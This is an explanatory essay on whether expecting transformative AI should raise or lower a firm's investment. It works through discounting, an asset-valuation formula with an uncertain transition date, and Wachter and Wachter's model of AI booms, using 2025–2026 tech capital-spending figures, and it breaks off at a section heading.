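# Whether Expecting Transformative AI Should Raise or Lower a Firm's Investment

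## The question and why the answer is not obvious

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by doing most of the work that people now do. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, and some doubt it ever will. People with short timelines believe that its arrival (the transition) is likely within a few years.

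A firm whose managers expect transformative AI still has to decide how many data centers, factories or new products to pay for now, when the economy that would reward those investments may soon look very different. Simple arguments point both ways. If AI that can do all human labor would be worth far more than all of today's money, almost any sum spent on reaching it is worth spending, a view that the essay *Will all this AI investment pay off?* relays before questioning it. But OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, advised its investors to think of their money as a donation because it could not tell what role money would play after such AI arrived, according to heise's *Investments are donations*.

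The essay lists seven conditions for today's investors to grow rich from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Three of them are that someone builds AGI, that the builder is a firm that exists now, and that it happens soon enough. The essay's guess is a 70 percent chance that all three hold, taking 2040 as the deadline. The essay's guesses for the other four are 20 percent that investors pick the right one of five laboratories, 80 percent that humanity survives, 90 percent that money still matters, and 20 percent that governments let owners keep enough of the gains to justify any amount of investment. Multiplying these guesses gives about a 2 percent chance that all seven conditions hold.

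These are guesses, as the author says, and multiplying them to get odds of 2 percent doesn't settle whether the investment is a good one. An investor who buys equal stakes in all five laboratories raises the odds of success to about 10 percent, but only a fifth of each dollar goes to the winning firm, so the expected gain is the same. Odds of 2 percent make a bad bet if the prize is ten times the stake and a very good one if it is a thousand times the stake, so the answer depends on how large the prize is for the people who paid for it. The arithmetic that firms use for ordinary investments is the place to start.

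### How a firm decides on an investment

An investment is a payment now in exchange for profits later. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today because the firm could invest today's dollar elsewhere. The required return, *r*, is the yearly return that an investment must offer to attract money. Discounting converts a profit that arrives in year *t* into its value today, which is profit / (1 + *r*)^*t*. If *r* is 10 percent, then $110 next year and $121 the year after are each worth $100 today. The textbook rule is to invest when the discounted profits add up to more than the cost.

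Suppose a server costs $1,000, brings in $230 a year after electricity and staff, and is worthless after six years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) quotes Google telling investors that its servers generally have useful lives of six years. At a required return of 10 percent, the six payments are worth $209, $190, $173, $157, $143 and $130 today. They add up to $1,002, so the server just about breaks even.

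Of the $230, $100 is the 10 percent return on the purchase price. The other $130 covers depreciation, the loss of value as an asset ages. If the firm sets that amount aside each year at the same 10 percent, it grows to $1,000 by the end of the sixth year, enough to buy the next server. Accountants usually spread the cost more crudely, in equal amounts over the asset's life, so heavy spending takes years to show up in reported profits. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent about $91 billion on long-lived assets in 2025 and charged about $21 billion of depreciation against its profits that year, according to its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, in a conference transcript from Alphabet (2026).

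Firms buy servers by the hundred thousand, and later servers earn less than earlier ones because the most valuable uses are filled first. The firm gains by adding servers until the next one would only just earn the required $230. Economists call that last server the marginal project. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, state the same condition as a formula in which the firm should invest until the expected marginal product of capital (the extra yearly output from one more dollar of it) equals the required return plus the rate of depreciation. In the server example, that sum is 10 cents plus about 13 cents per dollar invested. Their capital wears out by a fixed fraction each year, while the server fails all at once, but the logic is the same.

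A firm can earn large profits on the servers it already has and still lose money on the next one, so a profitable business is not in itself a reason to expand. A belief about the future changes the best level of investment only if it changes what the next project is expected to earn or what return investors demand.

In practice, the calculation starts from demand. Ashkenazi said the firm adds up what its own products and cloud customers will need, works out the computing capacity and its cost, asks what each use should yield, and then tracks the results. Some returns are near and fairly certain, she said, while others are long bets, as the self-driving venture Waymo once was. Spending can differ from the plan even within a single year. Alphabet had told investors to expect about $75 billion for 2025 but spent some $16 billion more, which she attributed to faster construction, earlier chip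 deliveries and stronger demand than expected.

A transition is much harder to fit into such a routine. Go back to the server, and suppose the managers know that the transition will come just after the third yearly payment, or just after the first. What the server is worth today depends on what it earns from then on:

| Yearly earnings after the transition | Transition after year 3 | Transition after year 1 |
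|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | $4,869 | $8,135 |
| Unchanged | $1,002 | $1,002 |
| Nothing | $572 | $209 |

Moving the date closer makes the server far more valuable in the top row, far less valuable in the bottom row, and leaves its value unchanged in the middle row. A short timeline therefore doesn't by itself raise or lower the server's value. It shifts weight from the years that the firm can forecast to the years that it cannot. If the transition brings a one-in-ten chance of tenfold earnings and nothing otherwise, the expected value is the same as with no transition, whichever date the managers believe in. The example simplifies the problem by assuming that managers know the date, which real managers don't, and by discounting profits after the transition at the same 10 percent as profits before it.

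### How much firms are spending

Capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) by the five largest US technology firms, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter compiled these figures, mostly from regulatory filings and earnings releases. As a share of US output, this spending rises from 0.6 percent in 2022 to a forecast 2.4 percent in 2026. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent in the late 1990s.

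The comparison is loose, though not by enough to change the order of magnitude. It sets worldwide spending against American output, and the spending totals include warehouses and offices that have little to do with AI. But the table also leaves out Elon Musk's xAI and four smaller data-center companies, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. Microsoft gives no formal yearly forecast, so analysts compiled its 2026 figure.

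At the end of October 2026, Fitzgerald put the year's planned spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion, up from $690 billion for the same four firms in the June table. If Oracle's $65 billion still holds, the total for all five is roughly $785–805 billion. The October range is slightly below July's, mainly because Microsoft cut its figure from $175 billion to $170 billion. Microsoft blamed late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers, so the cut looks more like a delay than a change of plan. Amazon says it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will likely spend a trillion dollars between them. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for all five in 2027, though no firm had issued formal guidance for that year when they wrote.

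The spending now uses most of the cash these businesses produce. The four firms' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, was about $62 billion in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The firms' combined market value fell by almost $900 billion after they reported results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of *Financial Times* reporting, although slower growth in Google's search business also contributed.

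These figures don't measure what the managers believe about the transition. Ashkenazi said that for several quarters running Google's cloud business had more demand than it could serve, and a firm in that position would build more data centers whether or not it expected transformative AI.

### Developers, owners of compute and ordinary firms

The same belief about the transition has different implications for different firms. A developer of frontier AI trains the most capable models and sells their use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a clear example, and its October 2026 prospectus (the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public) gives an unusually full view of such a business. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April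 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Musk's merged rocket and AI company, under terms that run into 2029. At full capacity, the SpaceXAI agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month. Six months at that rate would cost $18.6 billion, more than Anthropic's total revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue may well have grown a good deal by the time Anthropic has to pay the full amount, and the company is clearly counting on that growth.

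NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, because its customers mostly pay by usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Several of the cloud companies that supply its computing also sell competing AI models.

An owner of compute holds the chips, data centers and power that developers need to train and run models. It can sell capacity to whichever developer succeeds, so it has less need to guess the winner, but it is exposed if its largest customers cannot pay. The length of an asset's life also matters. Google's data centers have useful lives of seven to 40 years, and its servers six. A firm that expects the transition in three years should therefore expect a new server to earn about half its lifetime income before then, and a new 40-year building less than a tenth. About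 35 percent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went into data centers.

Many large firms play both roles. Alphabet develops the Gemini models, runs them on its own chips and rents out capacity to other developers, including rivals. For such a firm, it helps to ask which role a given project serves.

An ordinary firm, such as a grocery chain, hospital group or carmaker, neither builds nor hosts AI. It owns stores, vehicles, brands and the habits of its staff, and AI affects it as something to buy or as a competitor's advantage. In Wachter and Wachter's model, an AI boom leaves productivity in the rest of the economy unchanged. That simplification is reasonable for studying data-center spending, but it cannot hold for transformative AI in the full sense, because AI that does most of the work people now do would also do most of the work in a grocery chain.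 An ordinary firm may face more uncertainty than firms that build or host AI, since it controls neither the technology nor the hardware.

For all of these firms, profit measures what the owners receive, which can differ widely from what society gains. Suppose a drug company uses AI to halve the cost of a medicine and its competitors do the same within a year. Patients gain a great deal, but shareholders gain almost nothing. An investment can also profit its owners while putting other people at risk. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the insurance industry as a whole may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so other people bear any harm beyond the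 firm's assets. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety, which he called a governance issue.

Some developers have a legal form that obliges them to consider more than shareholder returns. OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, and OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a duty to advance the company's mission and to consider the broader interests of all stakeholders. It is hard to judge from outside how much this duty changes the firm's spending. For such a company, though, showing how much investment would be best for shareholders may not settle how much it should invest.

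### Four answers

People who accept short timelines still disagree about what a firm should do. Some say it should invest more, because a nearer and larger payoff raises the expected return on the next server or training run. Others say it should invest less, because rivals, governments or a change in what money can buy may leave the owners with little, and a nearer transition means this would happen sooner. Another argument is that data centers take years to build, so a firm that wants capacity when the transition comes has to build beforehand, even at a loss for a while. Still others would hold cash, buy assets that stay scarce, such as land, or spend on things other than capacity. A firm can combine these approaches, and two firms with the same beliefs can reasonably choose differently. An owner of compute might hurry to secure power for a new site while a grocery chain puts off a warehouse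 meant to last thirty years.

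## A rule for valuing an asset when the date of the transition is uncertain

If managers knew that the transition would come in exactly three years, they could value a server by adding three annual payments to whatever it earned afterwards. Nobody knows the date, and managers can usually give only a rough chance, such as one in four in any given year. The arrival rate, λ, is the chance per year that the transition happens, given that it has not happened yet. If λ is 5 percent, the average wait is 20 years and the chance of a transition within five years is 22 percent. If λ is 30 percent, the average wait is three years and four months, and the five-year chance is 78 percent. A firm with short timelines believes λ is closer to 30 percent.

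Three more numbers describe the asset. One unit of it earns π dollars a year after running costs. It depreciates at a rate δ, the fraction of the unit that wears out or goes out of date each year. Its post-transition worth, *W*, is the unit's value to its owner once the transition comes, relative to a purchase price of 1. A machine that has lost a quarter of its capacity by then counts as three-quarters of a unit, so it is worth three-quarters of *W*.

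### Deriving the value of one unit

Let *V* be the value today of one unit, and take a stretch of time so short that very little can happen in it, such as a day. Write its length in years as *dt*. Over that day the owner receives π*dt* in earnings. With probability λ*dt* the transition comes, and the owner then holds something worth *W*. Otherwise the owner still has the asset, slightly worn, and it is worth (1 − δ*dt*)*V*. Whatever the owner holds at the end of the day counts for slightly less today, by a factor of 1 − *r* *dt*, where *r* is the required return. Adding these pieces gives

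*V* = π*dt* + (1 − *r* *dt*) × [λ*dt* × *W* + (1 − λ*dt*)(1 − δ*dt*) × *V*]

Multiplying this out produces some terms that contain *dt* twice. For a period as short as a day they are tiny, and they vanish entirely as the period shrinks towards zero. What remains is

*V* = π*dt* + λ*W* *dt* + *V* − (*r* + δ + λ)*V* *dt*

Subtracting *V* from both sides and dividing by *dt* gives (*r* + δ + λ)*V* = π + λ*W*, and so

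***V* = (π + λ*W*) / (*r* + δ + λ)**

The numerator is a year's expected income, which is ordinary earnings plus the chance of a transition that year times the value of what the owner would then hold. The denominator is the sum of the discount rate, the depreciation rate and the chance of a transition, because money later is worth less than money now, the asset wears out, and the transition may end the income.

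If λ is zero, the value is π/(*r* + δ), and the asset breaks even when it earns *r* + δ per dollar of its price, as the server did. Economists call *r* + δ the user cost of capital, and *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* traces it to Dale Jorgenson's 1963 work.

*V* is a weighted average of the asset's value with no transition, π/(*r* + δ), and its post-transition worth, *W*. The weight on *W* is λ/(*r* + δ + λ), which grows with λ, so a nearer expected transition moves *V* towards *W*. This raises *V* if *W* is greater than π/(*r* + δ), lowers it if *W* is smaller, and leaves it unchanged if the two are equal.

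A marginal project costs 1 and just breaks even without a transition, so π/(*r* + δ) is 1. Shorter timelines then favor the project only if *W* is greater than 1, meaning that the unit must be worth more after the transition than it costs today. The same test applies to a project that breaks even with some chance of a transition already included, because raising λ from any starting value raises *V* exactly when *W* is greater than *V*, and *V* is 1 at break-even. A boom in AI or in the wider economy is not enough if a dollar of capital bought now leaves its owner with less than a dollar's worth afterwards.

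### Chips and a building

Consider two assets that each cost $100, with a required return of 10 percent. A batch of chips depreciates at 25 percent a year and earns $35. A building depreciates at 3 percent a year and earns $13. Without a transition each is worth exactly its price, since 35/0.35 and 13/0.13 are both 100. If λ is 5 percent and the aftermath leaves the chips worthless, their value is 35/0.40, or $87.50. If they would instead be worth $300 after the transition, the top of the fraction gains 5 percent of $300 and the value is 50/0.40, or $125. The other cases work the same way:

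| Asset | Worth after the transition | Value today, λ = 5% | Value today, λ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $0 | $88 | $54 |
| Building | $0 | $72 | $30 |
| Chips | $300 | $125 | $192 |
| Building | $300 | $156 | $240 |

If both assets become worthless after the transition, the building loses far more of its value than the chips do because its earnings arrive more slowly. An owner who loses everything after three years has already collected 65 percent of the chips' lifetime earnings, measured in today's dollars, but only 32 percent of the building's.

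If λ is 30 percent and both assets become worthless after the transition, the chips would have to bring in $65 a year instead of $35 to justify their price. The building would have to bring in $43 instead of $13, more than three times as much. Few landlords could raise rents that far, so a firm that expected its assets to become worthless would stop putting up buildings well before it stopped buying chips.

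The building also gains more in the good case, but that depends on how long the higher earnings last. Each asset is worth $300 at the transition if its earnings triple permanently and the required return and depreciation stay the same. If earnings instead triple for one year and then return to normal, the chips are worth $159 at the transition and the building $124, because one year is a larger share of the chips' shorter life. With λ at 30 percent, the chips are then worth $127 today and the building $117.

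Using the average transition date in an ordinary calculation gives the wrong value. If the managers knew that a worthless aftermath would begin in three years and four months, the chips would be worth $69. With a 30 percent arrival rate, which has the same average wait, they are worth $54. The value is lower because a constant arrival rate makes early dates more likely than late ones. The transition has a 63 percent chance of coming before the average date, and when it comes early, the firm loses the chips' most valuable years. When the aftermath is worth $300, using the average date undervalues the chips, giving $162 where the formula gives $192.

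### Sudden endings in finance

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) studies a firm that can pay a fixed cost for a project whose value fluctuates and may, at a random moment, fall to zero. One example is an innovator without patent protection whose product becomes useless when someone else introduces a better or cheaper one. The risk of a sudden fall has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so the firm can use the ordinary formula with λ, the hazard rate of the fall, added to the discount rate.

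*Multiple Stopping and Exercise Boundaries for American Put Options* (2026) proves the same thing for put options, which give the right to sell something at a set price, when the contract may vanish at a random moment. The chance that the contract still exists after *u* years is e^(−λ*u*), so a payoff *u* years away loses the same proportion of its value as it would if the interest rate were λ higher. In both cases the owner has nothing left after the event, so *W* = 0 and the formula for the chips becomes 35/(0.35 + λ).

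Damodaran (2016), a finance professor, argues in *The D(discount) rate is a receptacle for your hopes and fears* that the discount rate should reflect only the risks to a business that keeps going. He considers it badly suited to "truncation risk", the risk of an event such as nationalization or financial distress that ends the business. He disagrees with venture capitalists who raise the discount rate to make up for the many start-ups that will fail. A manager worried about the transition might do the same by demanding a higher return. Damodaran instead recommends estimating the probability of the event and its consequence, then taking the expected value, as he does for young biotech firms that may not get a drug approved.

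The formula for *V* follows that advice, since λ is a probability and *W* a consequence. The shortcut of only raising the discount rate keeps λ in the denominator but omits λ*W* from the numerator, which can cause a large error. Adding 30 points to the 10 percent discount rate gives the building a value of $30, which is right if it will be worthless after the transition. If it would be worth $300 afterwards, its value today is $240, and the shortcut underestimates that by seven-eighths.

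The mathematics also works when the event is good. *Optimal hitting time and perpetual option in a non-Lévy model* covers investment in a project whose surroundings can undergo a single drastic change, including one that helps the project. A harder problem is that, when investors dislike risk, McDonald and Siegel's result requires the sudden event to be unrelated to the other risks that affect the whole economy. A rival's new gadget plausibly meets that condition, but a transition that changes everyone's income at once does not, so *W* has to account for the worth of a dollar after the transition.

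### What goes into the post-transition worth

Disagreements about whether to invest are mostly disagreements about *W*. It helps to split it into four factors:

*W* = gross gain × appropriable share × share left by the state × worth of a dollar

The gross gain is the total value that one unit yields to everyone after the transition, per dollar of its price today. The appropriable share is the part of that gain that goes to the owner rather than to rivals, customers or suppliers. The share left by the state is what remains after taxes, profit caps and expropriation, which here includes outright seizure, forced stakes and control without ownership. The worth of a dollar is how much investors value a dollar received after the transition compared with one received if the transition had not come.

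Investors value a dollar more when they are poor than when they are rich, and economists call the weight they put on it the stochastic discount factor. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), on the sudden end of a program to engineer the climate, multiplies the chance of that event by the ratio of the weight after it to the weight before. If people's consumption falls, the event counts as more likely than it is, and if consumption rises, it counts as less likely. In the paper's formula, the weight is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ, where γ measures how strongly investors dislike risk. If γ is 2 and the transition doubles investors' consumption, a dollar received afterwards counts for a quarter of an ordinary dollar. If the transition halves their consumption, it counts for four ordinary dollars.

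Suppose, for illustration, that the gross gain is 20, the owner keeps 30 percent of it after competition, the state leaves the owner half of that, and a dollar after the transition is worth a quarter of a dollar today. Then *W* is 20 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.75. Shorter timelines therefore make the asset a worse purchase, even though it creates twenty times its cost in value. With λ at 30 percent, the $100 batch of chips is worth $88 and the building $83.

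If the worth of a dollar doubles to 0.5 and nothing else changes, *W* becomes 1.5, the chips are worth $123 and the building $135, and shorter timelines become a reason to invest more. Doubling any other factor would have the same effect, because the factors are multiplied together. Two people who agree completely about the technology and taxes can therefore still disagree about whether to build, if one expects investors to be twice as rich after the transition and the other expects them to be no richer.

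Multiplying one best guess for each factor can give the wrong value, though, because the factors are likely to move together. The largest gains might bring the heaviest taxes and make investors so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters to them. For example, there might be two equally likely outcomes. In the modest one, the gross gain is 2, the state leaves 90 percent and a dollar is worth 0.45. In the enormous one, the gross gain is 38, the state leaves 10 percent and a dollar is worth 0.05. The owner keeps 30 percent against competitors in both. The averages are the same as before (a gain of 20, half left by the state, a dollar worth a quarter), so multiplying them still gives 0.75. But *W* is 0.24 in the modest outcome and 0.06 in the enormous one, so its average is 0.15, a fifth of 0.75.

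Links between the factors can also favor the investor. The two gains are still 38 and 2, and the state's share and the worth of a dollar are fixed at their averages. If the enormous gain goes to a single dominant firm that keeps 55 percent of it, while competition in the modest outcome leaves the owner only 5 percent, the average share is still 30 percent. But the average *W* is now 1.31, so shorter timelines would favor investing more. A firm does better to describe a few whole outcomes, work out *W* in each and average the results than to argue about each factor separately.

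### The 2 percent chain of odds

*Will all this AI investment pay off?* multiplies five probabilities, 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2, to get about 2 percent, and each corresponds to a part of the formula. The 70 percent chance that an existing firm builds AGI by 2040 implies a λ of about 8.6 percent a year, if the arrival rate is constant from 2026. The 20 percent chance of picking the right laboratory affects the appropriable share, and the 20 percent chance that governments allow large enough gains affects the share left by the state. The odds that humanity survives and that money persists affect the worth of a dollar.

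The chain has no number for the gross gain, but the formula shows how large it would have to be. Without the 70 percent, the remaining odds multiply to 2.9 percent, so *W* is greater than 1 if success pays more than about 35 times the price of the asset. A lottery ticket with the full 2 percent odds would have to pay about 50 times its price, because a losing ticket is worth nothing, whereas a marginal asset covers its cost through ordinary earnings if the transition never comes.

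For the same reason, 2 percent is too low for the chance that an investor in AI avoids a loss. The chain gives the odds of a fortune and counts anything less as failure. Governments might take 70 percent of a very large gain and still leave the owners much richer. The essay describes the outcomes as covering a very wide range and the 20 percent guess as going "by vibes alone". An average share over the possible outcomes can represent that range, unlike a single yes-or-no probability.

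The chain also fits some investors better than others. An owner of compute doesn't need to pick the winning laboratory, because the winner will need chips from somebody, but a footnote in the essay is not very encouraging about this. If a future company builds the technology and has to buy up everyone's chips to run it, the current owners will make some money, but the developer will probably keep most of the value. The hardware may also be made by companies that don't exist yet. In the formula, these possibilities would mean a small appropriable share for the chips, or a high δ.

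Another of the essay's doubts is whether many investors would hold a long-odds bet for years or decades without selling when progress appears to slow. An owner can sell before the transition, but the price depends on what buyers believe at the time. If the chips would be worth $300 afterwards and buyers cut their estimate of λ from 30 to 5 percent, the price of a new batch falls from $192 to $125, even though the chips earn as much as before. The price of the building falls from $240 to $156. An investor who may have to sell is exposed to changes in buyers' beliefs about when the transition will come, as well as to the transition itself.

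### Where the rule stops working

The formula treats the transition as one abrupt event with the same chance every year. AI might instead change the economy in stages, with each stage changing what the next one is worth. The yearly chance also need not be constant. Some people think that transformative AI will come either in the next few years or not for a long time, because spending can't keep growing at its present pace. Wachter and Wachter make a similar assumption about further jumps in AI productivity, with a 50 percent chance in each of two years and then about 4 percent a year after 2030. If λ were 30 percent for five years and zero after that, the building that becomes worthless after the transition would be worth $38 today, compared with $30 under a constant rate. The value of the chips would hardly change, at $56 compared with $54, because few of them would still be working after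 five years.

Keeping the required return at 10 percent is another simplification. Investors who expect to be much richer soon would want to lend less and borrow more now, which pushes interest rates up. Today's market interest rate may therefore already partly reflect the expected transition. A firm that uses that rate and also lowers the value of a dollar in *W* could count the same effect twice.

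The formula also treats π and *W* as fixed, which holds for one firm acting alone but not once its rivals share its beliefs. With λ at 30 percent and chips worth $300 after the transition, a firm would break even on new chips that lost $25 a year until then. But if every firm bought chips on those terms, there would be so many after the transition that each would be worth less than $300. An existing chip can be worth much more than a new one costs only while new ones are slow or hard to make. If instead all owners expect their assets to be worthless after the transition, they build less, capacity becomes scarce, and the remaining assets earn more until then.

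In a footnote, McDonald and Siegel credit the economist Robert Merton with first showing, in 1976, that the chance of a stock's complete ruin acts like a higher interest rate. But a greater chance of ruin makes an option to buy the stock more valuable in Merton's result, while it makes the option to invest less valuable in McDonald and Siegel's. The results differ because Merton starts from a given stock price, and a stock that might be wiped out has to grow faster while it survives to be worth that price. McDonald and Siegel's project does not grow faster to compensate for the risk. A firm using the formula for *V* has to decide which case applies, because a higher chance that its chips will be worthless after the transition lowers their value only if their earnings do not rise to make up for it.

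The same beliefs can also change how owners use an asset. An owner who expects machines to be worthless after the transition has reason to run them harder and skimp on maintenance, which raises both π and δ. An owner who can store the asset may instead use it more slowly. In *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981) studied how fast to use up a natural resource when a new technology will arrive at an unknown date. They found that in many circumstances the uncertainty leads to faster use at first if the stock is small and to more conservation if it is large.

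Finally, a firm may do better to wait even when an asset is worth more than its price. If the firm can't undo the investment, buying now gives up the chance to decide later. McDonald and Siegel found that, under reasonable assumptions, it can be best to wait until a project is worth twice what it costs.

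## How a nearer boom raises the best level of investment

The strongest reason to think AI capital will be worth more after the transition than it costs today is that better AI makes the hardware it runs on more valuable. If a new model does twice as much useful work on the same chips, every existing data center can earn more as soon as the model comes out, so a firm that expects such a jump has reason to own more data centers beforehand. Wachter and Wachter turn this reasoning into a formula for how much more to build. The research group Epoch AI, using a very different model, arrives at a far larger increase.

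### Building before the boom

In Wachter and Wachter's model, the AI sector's yearly output depends on its capital, *K*, and its productivity, *z*:

*Y* = *z*^(1−α) × *K*^α

In the model, α is 1/3, so 10 percent more capital raises output by only about 3 percent, and each extra dollar of capital adds less than the one before. Each year, productivity either jumps by a factor of e^ξ (a boom), with probability *p*, or stays the same. Firms must choose next year's capital before they know whether a boom will happen.

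If the boom comes, the firm has the capital it planned for but much higher productivity, and the output from its last dollar of capital rises by a factor of e^((1−α)ξ). Averaging this with the outcome in which nothing happens gives

**Ω(*p*) = (1 − *p*) + *p* × e^((1−α)ξ)**

The chance of a boom multiplies the expected earnings of the last dollar of capital by a factor, Ω. The firm keeps adding capital until those earnings fall back to the required return plus depreciation. They fall fairly slowly as capital grows, so the best capital stock rises by a larger factor, Ω^(1/(1−α)), which is Ω^1.5 when α is 1/3.

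Wachter and Wachter estimate that a boom multiplies productivity by 2.69, or roughly 2.7. The last dollar of capital then earns 2.69^(2/3), or 1.93, times as much. If the chance of a boom next year is one in two, Ω is 1.47 and the best capital stock is 1.47^1.5, or 1.78, times as large as it would be with no chance of a boom. They report the capital stocks for chances of 0, 4 and 50 percent, and the formula gives the remaining row:

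| Chance of a boom next year | Ω | Best capital stock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | $1,669 billion | none |
| 4% | 1.04 | $1,763 billion | +6% |
| 30% | 1.28 | $2,418 billion | +45% |
| 50% | 1.47 | $2,966 billion | +78% |

In this model, the last dollar of capital has to earn 40 cents a year to cover a required return of 15 percent and depreciation of 25 percent. If firms ignored a 50 percent chance of a boom and stopped at $1,669 billion, that dollar would earn 77 cents with a boom and 40 cents without one, so its expected earnings would be 59 cents. At $2,966 billion, it earns 53 cents with a boom and 27 cents without one, so its expected earnings are 40 cents. A firm that follows the rule therefore knows that it will have built too much if the boom doesn't come.

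This result depends on the boom raising productivity without adding capital, so that firms still have to buy the extra machines. Wachter and Wachter adapted their model from research on rare disasters, including a 2012 model by François Gourio in which a disaster destroys productivity and capital in the same proportion. If both fall by half, each surviving machine earns what it did before, so firms already have the capital they want and investment doesn't respond. Likewise, a boom that multiplied both productivity and the number of machines by 2.69 would give firms no reason to build more.

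The model understates the case for building early in one respect. It assumes firms can buy any amount of capital at an unchanged price as soon as a boom arrives, so owning capital beforehand gains them only one year of unusually high earnings. For the same reason, only next year's chance of a boom affects this year's spending. A firm certain of a boom in three years would invest nothing extra today. Wachter and Wachter note that the chance of a boom in later years also matters when capacity takes time to build, as it does with data centers.

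The model also assumes that firms can undo a mistake for free. Suppose the chance of a boom is 50 percent in two successive years and then drops to 4 percent, and no boom comes. Firms would have about $2,225 billion of capital left after depreciation but would want only $1,763 billion. In the model they sell the extra $460 billion or so at the price of new capital, which Wachter and Wachter call an artifact of leaving out adjustment costs. Real firms could hardly sell that many unwanted chips without a large loss. If they took that loss into account, they would build less than the model's $2,966 billion.

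A full AI transition would be much larger than one of these booms. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted millions of AI systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as the equivalent of 300 million more workers, which would expand the AI sector's output about 22-fold from its 2027 level. If productivity could jump by a factor of 22, a 10 percent chance of it happening next year would give an Ω of 1.69 and raise the best capital stock by 119 percent, more than a 50 percent chance of the smaller boom would. This is the strongest form of the argument for investing more, because a firm can think the transition unlikely in any given year and still have good reason to build heavily for it.

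### Where the factor of 2.7 comes from

Wachter and Wachter infer the size of the boom from what the five largest technology firms are spending. They treat 2022, when these firms spent $155 billion, as a normal year in which investment just replaced worn-out capital. With depreciation of 25 percent, that implies a capital stock of $620 billion. Actual and forecast spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. They then ask how much productivity must have risen for this to be the right amount:

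e^ξ = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.69

With that factor, the $2,452 billion divides into $155 billion for replacing old capital in the first year, about $1,050 billion for raising the stock to its new level, and about $1,250 billion, or about half the total, for three years of upkeep on the larger stock.

The estimate is sensitive to how fast the capital wears out. An alternative calculation in the paper's appendix counts long-lived buildings and power equipment separately from chips and uses an average depreciation rate of 15 percent. At that rate, the same method gives a factor of 2.2 instead of 2.7. With that smaller boom, a 50 percent chance raises the best capital stock by 57 percent instead of 78 percent. Wachter and Wachter keep 2.7 as their main estimate, arguing that the boom is a real change in productivity whose size shouldn't depend on depreciation conventions.

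They treat the spending up to 2027 as a response to a boom that has already happened and that firms did not foresee. The forecasts of growth come from adding two possible further booms of the same size, in 2029 and 2030. Wachter and Wachter chose a 50 percent chance for each because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event:

| Further booms by 2030 | Probability | Growth in GDP due to AI by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
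|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Even the lowest figure is far above the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, which Wachter and Wachter cite, that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years. But the wide range in the table comes mostly from the assumption of two coin flips. They also admit that it is unrealistic to assume firms learn only in 2028 that more booms are likely. If managers already expect more booms, some of today's spending is preparation for them, and the boom that has already happened is smaller than 2.7.

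Their 4 percent yearly chance of a boom after 2030 comes from the stock market. They estimate that share prices make sense if dividends grow by about 7 percent a year, which a 4 percent chance produces on average. The 4 percent figure therefore relies on investors' beliefs, much as the estimate of 2.7 relies on managers' beliefs.

A firm can't use the factor of 2.7 as evidence that it should invest, because Wachter and Wachter get it by assuming that the last dollar of current spending breaks even and then calculating how big a boom would make that true. If the five firms had planned to spend twice as much over the four years, the same calculation would give a factor of about 4.9, and the larger sum would look just as justified. Wachter and Wachter claim to identify the boom that managers believe has occurred, and they name two ways in which the belief could be wrong or the spending excessive.

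Firms can invest too much in a bubble, as they did in the late 1990s, when they laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers wanted. Wachter and Wachter write that if the AI boom fails to materialize, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". Firms can also invest too much in a race where the winner takes most of the market. Each firm invests as if it might win, and together they invest more than the whole market can repay.

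To check how much a race could distort the result, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm as though it expected to be the only survivor. The implied boom is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Every firm's spending still requires a large boom, but a race could still distort the result, because five firms can't all be the only survivor and most of them would be wrong even if the boom came. Wachter and Wachter also point out that cautious managers or firms protecting a monopoly would invest too little, in which case the true boom would be larger than 2.7.

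The formula for Ω isn't circular in this way. A firm with its own reasons to believe particular values of *p* and ξ, such as measurements of what AI systems can do, can use the formula to calculate how much more to build.

### GATE and the $25 trillion

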